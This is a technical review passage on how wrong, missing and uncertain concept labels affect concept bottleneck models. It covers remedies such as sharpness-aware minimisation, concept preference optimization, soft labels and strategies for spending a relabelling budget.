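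Wrong labels change how much extra weight positive examples should get. If a concept is truly present in 10% of photographs, the usual weight is 9. With 20% of the labels flipped, that weight would raise the score of a photograph without the concept from 0.2 to 0.69, so the model would answer "present" every time. A weight of 2.85, calculated from the labels after flipping, gives a score of 0.42 and avoids this problem.

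### Random flips, class errors and honest doubt

Random flips are the easiest label errors to repair, because a majority vote within each class corrects most of them. For a species with 24 photographs and no variation between birds, the vote is wrong less than 0.1% of the time when 20% of the labels are flipped, and about 16% of the time when 40% are flipped.

Errors tied to a class, such as those from copying one label to all its examples, do not cancel out. Every photograph of a species repeats the mistake, so a model can learn it perfectly. Park and colleagues asked ChatGPT to label each CUB species for the usual concepts and reported that its labels matched the dataset's only 21.8% of the time. Always answering "absent" would match about 80% of the labels, so the 21.8% figure probably measures something other than ordinary agreement. A CBM trained on ChatGPT's labels still identified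 68.5% of the birds, compared with 74.3% for one trained on the dataset's labels. The species predictor can use a wrong label as long as it is consistent, because the label still helps identify the species. A user who corrected such a concept to its true value could make the prediction worse.

Annotators' doubt is different from both because there may be no correct label to recover, such as when a bird's belly is between red and rufous or its tail is hidden. Forcing annotators to answer yes or no makes their doubt look like an error.

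### How flipped labels affect a CBM

Park and colleagues randomly flipped 10 to 40% of the concept labels in CUB and AwA2. They also changed the same share of task labels, but the concept flips alone did almost as much damage as both changes together. Most of their experiments used independent training, so the species predictor also learned from the flipped labels. The next table gives the CUB results in percent. The alignment score measures how closely the model's internal representations match the true concepts.

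| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Alignment score | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5 | 84.3 | 74.3 |
| 20% | 91.6 | 71.8 | 50.4 |
| 40% | 85.4 | 58.4 | 4.0 |

The seemingly small drop in concept accuracy raises the number of wrong concepts for the average bird from four to about nine when 20% of the labels are flipped, and to 16 when 40% are. AwA2 held up better. Its task accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 82.3% with 20% of the labels flipped, although it dropped to 41.9% with 40% flipped.

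Correcting the predicted concepts shows which part of the model causes the errors. Replacing every predicted concept with its true value gave a species accuracy of 99.8% with no flipped labels, 95.7% with 20% flipped and 53.1% with 40% flipped. At 20%, the species predictor still works well when given the right concepts, so most of the loss comes from the concept predictor. At 40%, the species predictor has also learned the wrong associations. Even with all its concepts corrected, it is less accurate than the model trained on clean labels is without corrections. Models trained on flipped labels were also more sensitive to mistaken corrections.

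How the two parts are trained affects where wrong labels reduce accuracy. Each cell of this table lists four CUB accuracies in percent, with 10, 20, 30 and 40% of the labels flipped.

| Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 93.8 / 91.6 / 89.1 / 85.4 | 57.7 / 50.3 / 23.3 / 4.0 |
| Sequential | 93.8 / 91.6 / 89.1 / 85.4 | 66.6 / 59.3 / 47.0 / 6.1 |
| Joint | 85.9 / 78.4 / 67.6 / 57.3 | 75.2 / 69.2 / 59.8 / 50.1 |

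Joint training protects the species predictions but makes the concept predictions worse. With 20% or more of the labels flipped, its concept accuracy is below the roughly 80% achieved by always answering "absent", yet it still recognises at least half of the birds, probably because of leakage. Someone who monitored only the task score would choose joint training here and get the least trustworthy concepts.

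### Do a few concepts carry most of the loss?

Park and colleagues call a concept "susceptible" if its accuracy falls by more than the average drop across all 112 concepts. About 23% of the concepts are susceptible. With 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 66.5% on these concepts and 99.0% on the rest; with 40% flipped, it was 39.6% and 98.6%. In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the species prediction were all susceptible.

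The set of fragile concepts may differ between species, as it does in the paper's example of a single sparrow, and consist mostly of the concepts that the species has. This is a simpler explanation than that some concepts are inherently fragile and need more careful labelling. An accuracy of 39.6% on yes-or-no questions is worse than guessing, and random flips should not do that to a concept across all birds. The set's share of 23% is also close to CUB's base rate of 20%. If this explanation is right, a model trained on flipped labels misses a third to three fifths of the concepts that are present and seldom predicts one that is absent. This would also explain the overlap with the influential concepts, because a species predictor relies heavily on the features that a bird has.

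If so, the practical lesson is about positive labels rather than particular concepts. The opening example also suggests this, since random flips damage the "present" labels far more than the "absent" ones.

### Flatter minima and targeted corrections

The study's remedy during training is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. At each step, it first moves the weights w a short distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss fastest:

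w + ρ · ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) computes the gradient at perturbed weights and uses it to update the original weights. Park and colleagues show that, in a simplified two-layer linear CBM, an approximate form of SAM acts like a penalty on large activations and large final-layer weights. This penalty makes it harder for the model to fit isolated wrong labels.

SAM gives a small improvement. With 20% of labels flipped on CUB, it raised concept accuracy from 91.6% to 92.5% and species accuracy from 50.4% to 54.2%. With 40% flipped, species accuracy rose only from 4.0% to 5.0%. SAM helped even more on clean labels, where species accuracy rose from 74.3% to 79.0%, so it seems to improve this network's training in general rather than specifically counter wrong labels. For CEMs, SAM raised accuracy on the susceptible concepts by only 0.1 to 0.2 points.

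SAM did predict concepts more accurately than two other methods for noisy labels. In a separate test with 30% flips, its concept accuracy was 90.0%, compared with 70.7% for label smoothing and 81.6% for symmetric cross-entropy. Species accuracy was about the same for SAM (26.6%) and symmetric cross-entropy (27.0%).

At test time, the researchers ask a person to correct the concepts with the highest entropy. Correcting the concepts that the flips damaged most would be ideal, but finding them requires a second model trained on clean labels. Entropy can be computed without that second model, and among the susceptible concepts it was positively correlated with the loss of accuracy. The table gives species accuracy on CUB, in percent, after 0, 5 and 10 corrections per bird.

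| Labels flipped | Random concepts corrected | Most uncertain concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3 / 75.6 / 76.8 | 74.3 / 81.8 / 87.0 |
| 20% | 50.3 / 56.2 / 62.1 | 50.3 / 71.2 / 82.0 |
| 40% | 4.0 / 4.8 / 6.3 | 4.0 / 6.9 / 10.7 |

With 20% of labels flipped, correcting five well-chosen concepts per bird recovered most of the lost accuracy, and adding SAM brought accuracy with ten corrections to 85.1%. With 40% flipped, neither remedy was enough to restore the model's accuracy. Corrections also move the work from training to use, because someone has to check five or ten concepts for every new bird. The experiment assumes this person is always right.

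A majority vote on each concept label within a species would be a useful comparison for all these methods. The study used class-level labels for CUB, so if the species labels are correct, voting would fix nearly all the label errors at 20% noise without changing the training. These methods matter more for data where concepts vary within a class.

### Learning from preferences

Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, change the loss function instead. Their method, Concept Preference Optimization (CPO), adapts Direct Preference Optimization, which trains language models on pairs of responses in which people preferred one. CPO assumes only that the recorded labels are better than the model's own predictions, not that they are correct.

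Let c be the recorded concept vector for photograph x, and c′ a vector sampled from the model's current predictions. If a reward r measures how well a vector describes the photograph, the usual model of preferences is

P(c preferred to c′) = σ(r(x, c) − r(x, c′))

Suppose the concept predictor P(c | x) should earn a high average reward without moving too far from a prior P₀(c | x). The best predictor then has the form

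P(c | x) = P₀(c | x) · exp(r(x, c)/β) / Z(x)

where β sets the strength of the prior and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, c) = β log [P(c | x) / P₀(c | x)] + β log Z(x)

Both vectors belong to the same photograph, so Z(x) cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. No separate reward model is needed. With β = 1 and a prior that treats all vectors equally, the loss becomes

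L_CPO = −log [P(c | x) / (P(c | x) + P(c′ | x))]

For a single yes-or-no concept, if the sampled value matches the label, the loss is the constant log 2, so the model learns nothing. If the sampled value differs from the label, the two probabilities add up to 1 and the loss is the ordinary cross-entropy, −log P(c | x).

Let p be the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. Cross-entropy moves the concept's score towards the label with a gradient of size 1 − p. CPO applies the same gradient only when the sample differs from the label, which happens with probability 1 − p, so its average gradient has size (1 − p)².

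| Probability given to the recorded label | Pull under cross-entropy | Average pull under CPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

A wrong label therefore always contributes a smaller gradient under CPO than under cross-entropy. Penaloza and colleagues use this to prove that label noise changes CPO's gradient less than it changes cross-entropy's. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it sounds, because CPO also shrinks the gradient from correct labels, and halving the cross-entropy loss would also reduce the effect of noise. If a partly trained model gives a correct label a probability of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, the wrong label's gradient is nine times as large as the correct label's under cross-entropy and 81 times as large under CPO. CPO protects most against wrong labels early in training, when most probabilities are near 0.5, and the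 researchers' gradient measurements also show the largest difference then.

CPO also makes the model less confident. If 20% of the labels for a clearly visible red belly are wrong, the average gradient of cross-entropy is zero at a probability of 0.8. The average gradient of CPO, given above, is zero where 0.8(1 − p)² = 0.2p², which gives p ≈ 0.67. This is still above 0.5, so the model correctly predicts a red belly, but it understates how often the label is "present". This fits the reported finding that CPO gave higher uncertainty for most concepts. The higher uncertainty can help people decide which concepts to check, but the probabilities may need recalibrating before anyone relies on their exact values.

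### Where CPO helps and where it doesn't

Penaloza and colleagues report that when 10 to 40% of the labels were flipped at random, CBMs trained with CPO lost the least task accuracy on CUB, AwA2 and CelebA. Corrections continued to work until the flips reached 40%, when they became much less effective.

A harder test changed labels within groups of related concepts, like an annotator calling a red wing brown. The next table shows task accuracy in percent and concept AUC with labels changed in 10, 20, 30 and 40% of the groups.

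| Dataset, model and loss | Task accuracy | Concept AUC |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, CBM, cross-entropy | 74.1 / 71.9 / 68.1 / 68.2 | 0.91 / 0.85 / 0.76 / 0.65 |
| CUB, CBM, CPO | 79.6 / 79.3 / 78.4 / 78.0 | 0.94 / 0.89 / 0.80 / 0.70 |
| CUB, CEM, cross-entropy | 72.8 / 67.4 / 67.1 / 66.7 | 0.89 / 0.80 / 0.70 / 0.61 |
| CUB, CEM, CPO | 76.6 / 75.7 / 74.4 / 73.6 | 0.88 / 0.84 / 0.81 / 0.72 |
| AwA2, CBM, cross-entropy | 87.9 / 88.0 / 88.0 / 87.8 | 0.92 / 0.88 / 0.82 / 0.74 |
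| AwA2, CBM, CPO | 89.4 / 88.9 / 88.3 / 87.7 | 0.94 / 0.90 / 0.85 / 0.89 |
| AwA2, CEM, cross-entropy | 88.6 / 88.4 / 86.4 / 87.0 | 0.94 / 0.90 / 0.74 / 0.65 |
| AwA2, CEM, CPO | 89.5 / 88.7 / 88.2 / 88.3 | 0.93 / 0.87 / 0.77 / 0.69 |

When the CBM was trained with CPO on CUB, its species accuracy fell by less than two points as the share of wrong labels rose from 10% to 40%, but its concept AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.70.

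On AwA2, the gain in task accuracy was small, and it disappeared for the CBM at 40% noise. CPO also lowered the CEM's concept AUC on both datasets at 10% noise, and on AwA2 at 20%. The AwA2 CBM's jump from 0.85 to 0.89 as noise rose from 30% to 40% is hard to explain, so that figure needs confirming.

Without added noise, CPO raised the CBM's species accuracy on CUB from 75.3% to 80.0%, nearly as large a gain as under 10% noise. But it lowered concept AUC on CelebA, from 0.873 to 0.857 for the CBM and from 0.875 to 0.853 for the CEM. Some of the CBM's improvement could also come from random corrections made during training, which the researchers describe for CEMs and for models that used CPO, but not for the plain CBM with cross-entropy.

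CPO is nevertheless cheap to try, since it adds about 5% to the training time of a CBM and no new parameters.

### Is a blank better than a doubtful label?

Another option is to delete doubtful labels and train with a masked loss that skips the blanks. To estimate how much wrong labels hurt, suppose a concept is present in half of the photographs and the model must learn a faint visual cue to it. Flipping a share γ of the labels multiplies the correlation between cue and label by 1 − 2γ. The number of labels needed to detect a correlation is inversely proportional to its square, so N of these noisy labels are about as useful as N(1 − 2γ)² correct ones.

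| Share of labels affected | Worth of the labels if these are missing | Worth if these are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 64% |
| 20% | 80% | 36% |
| 30% | 70% | 16% |
| 40% | 60% | 4% |

By this measure, losing 60% of the labels does about as much harm as flipping 18% of them, and losing 90% does about as much as flipping 34%. If more than half the labels are wrong, the model learns the concept backwards, whereas if 90% are missing, it still has a tenth of them, all correct. Flipped labels do more harm when a concept is rare. At a base rate of 10%, flipping 20% of the labels leaves the set worth only 17% as much as if all were correct.

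Leaving doubtful labels blank is not always better, because nobody knows exactly which labels are wrong. Suppose half of the labels are marked doubtful and 10% of the confident half are wrong. Deleting the doubtful half helps only if more than a third of it is wrong. On CUB, Saralajew and colleagues found that keeping only the answers that workers had marked "definitely" removed almost half of the answers but raised agreement with the class table only from 82% to 84%. If disagreement meant error, about 20% of the doubtful answers and 16% of the confident ones would be wrong, and deleting the doubtful ones would lose over 40% of the labels' worth. Weighting each label by 1 − 2γ, where γ is the estimated error rate for its level of confidence, is at least as good as either keeping or deleting all the doubtful ones.

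Missing labels also do less harm when another source can supply them. In *Federated Concept-Based Models*, Fenoglio, Casanova and colleagues (2026) consider organisations, such as hospitals, that train a shared model without pooling their data and have each labelled different concepts. Each organisation updates only the parts of the model for which it has labels, so it doesn't have to guess the labels it lacks. A server then averages each part over the organisations that trained it, giving more weight to larger datasets.

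On a synthetic insurance task, the average task accuracy of a CBM was 30.9% when each participant trained alone, 69.5% with this method and 76.3% when all data and labels were pooled. The first figure is lower because it counts participants with no task labels at chance level. On chest X-rays, the shared CBM scored 67.6% and the pooled one 73.9%. Fenoglio and colleagues show that a model can tolerate many missing labels if different participants are missing different ones. A hospital that doubts its labels for one finding could leave them out and rely on other hospitals' labels, provided that they define the finding in the same way.

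### Labels that record doubt

A soft label records how sure the annotator is that the concept is present. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model predicts the same probability, so if an annotator is 70% sure that the belly is red, training moves the model's prediction towards 0.7 instead of 1.

Collins and colleagues collected labels of this kind by asking crowdworkers for probabilities. Their dataset, CUB-S, contains 4,984 judgements about 178 birds from CUB's test set. For each question, workers selected the answers they found plausible and dragged bars to show how likely each one was. CBMs and CEMs had both consistently misclassified about half of the photographs, so the set is harder than CUB as a whole.

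The workers tended to be overconfident. They gave unlikely answers too little probability and likely answers too much, and they chose 0 and 100 most often. They also rarely chose the obscure colour "buff", even where it fitted. Regular errors like these are easier to correct than random ones. However, the researchers measured calibration against the average label for each species, which penalises workers for reporting doubt about a hidden tail. Average calibration also looks better because workers correctly gave zero to many rare options, such as purple.

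The certainty ratings in the original CUB labels are cruder. Turning "probably" into a number requires an assumption, and Collins and colleagues found that the choice of number could greatly change the effect of corrections. Someone unsure whether a beak is dagger-shaped or pointed may still be certain that it isn't rounded, and spreading the remaining probability over every shape made corrections much less useful than dividing it between the plausible ones.

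Models trained only on yes-or-no labels handled uncertain corrections badly. On chest X-rays and a synthetic task of adding handwritten digits, even moderate uncertainty at test time reduced the benefit of corrections. This may be partly because a CEM given a probability of 0.5 uses an even mixture of its "present" and "absent" vectors, which may have been rare in training. Training on soft labels helped, even when the level of uncertainty differed between training and use, but labels that were too soft did harm.

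On CUB, models trained on the average uncertainty of all workers who had labelled a species did better than models trained on each worker's own uncertainty, probably because averaging, like voting, removes some individual errors.

These gains only partly carried over to the real judgements in CUB-S. Some uncertain corrections turned a wrong prediction into a right one, and others turned a right prediction into a wrong one. CUB-S was used only for testing, so the experiments don't show how well a model would do if trained on labels of this quality. Collecting enough of them would be slow, because people take substantially longer to state probabilities than to tick boxes. Soft labels are most worth the effort for concepts on which competent people disagree.

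### Relabelling, second opinions or new examples

With a fixed budget, a team can have a better judge review existing labels, have a second person of the same kind as the first label the same examples, or label new examples once. The best choice depends on whether the errors are independent and how much it costs to obtain another example.

A few second opinions can help to find out how bad the labels are. If two people make independent errors at the same rate γ, they disagree on a share

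d = 2γ(1 − γ)

of the examples. Disagreement on 32% of them implies an error rate of 20%. The 6% disagreement between SkinCon's dermatologists implies about 3%, but most clinical terms are absent from most images, so the error rate among the "present" labels could be much higher. Shared mistakes don't show up at all. If both people take every rufous belly for red, they agree perfectly.

When new examples are free, a labelling budget is better spent on them than on second opinions. Suppose annotators are wrong 20% of the time and the budget covers 3,000 judgements. Labelling 3,000 photographs once is worth about 1,080 correct labels by the earlier formula. Labelling 1,000 photographs three times and taking the majority cuts the error rate to 10.4%, but is worth only about 630. Repeated labelling becomes the better choice once obtaining a new example costs more than about 1.7 times as much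 as a judgement. This will often be the case for medical scans, where each new example may require another patient, but seldom for photographs of birds.

Having an expert recheck labels works best when the errors are concentrated. In the opening example, the 260 "present" labels contain 180 of the 200 mistakes, so rechecking 26% of the labels would find 90% of the errors. If annotators mostly overlook the concept, the errors are among the "absent" labels. An expert could then start with the "absent" examples that a model rates most likely to contain the concept, as long as the model was not trained on those labels. This will miss errors tied to a class, because the model has learned them too. The expert can find those by checking a few examples from every class, including some where the model's prediction matches the label.

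A second annotator should check the test labels first. If a model is right 95% of the time but 10% of the test labels are wrong at random, its measured accuracy will be 86%. More test examples would make that figure more precise without bringing it closer to 95%.
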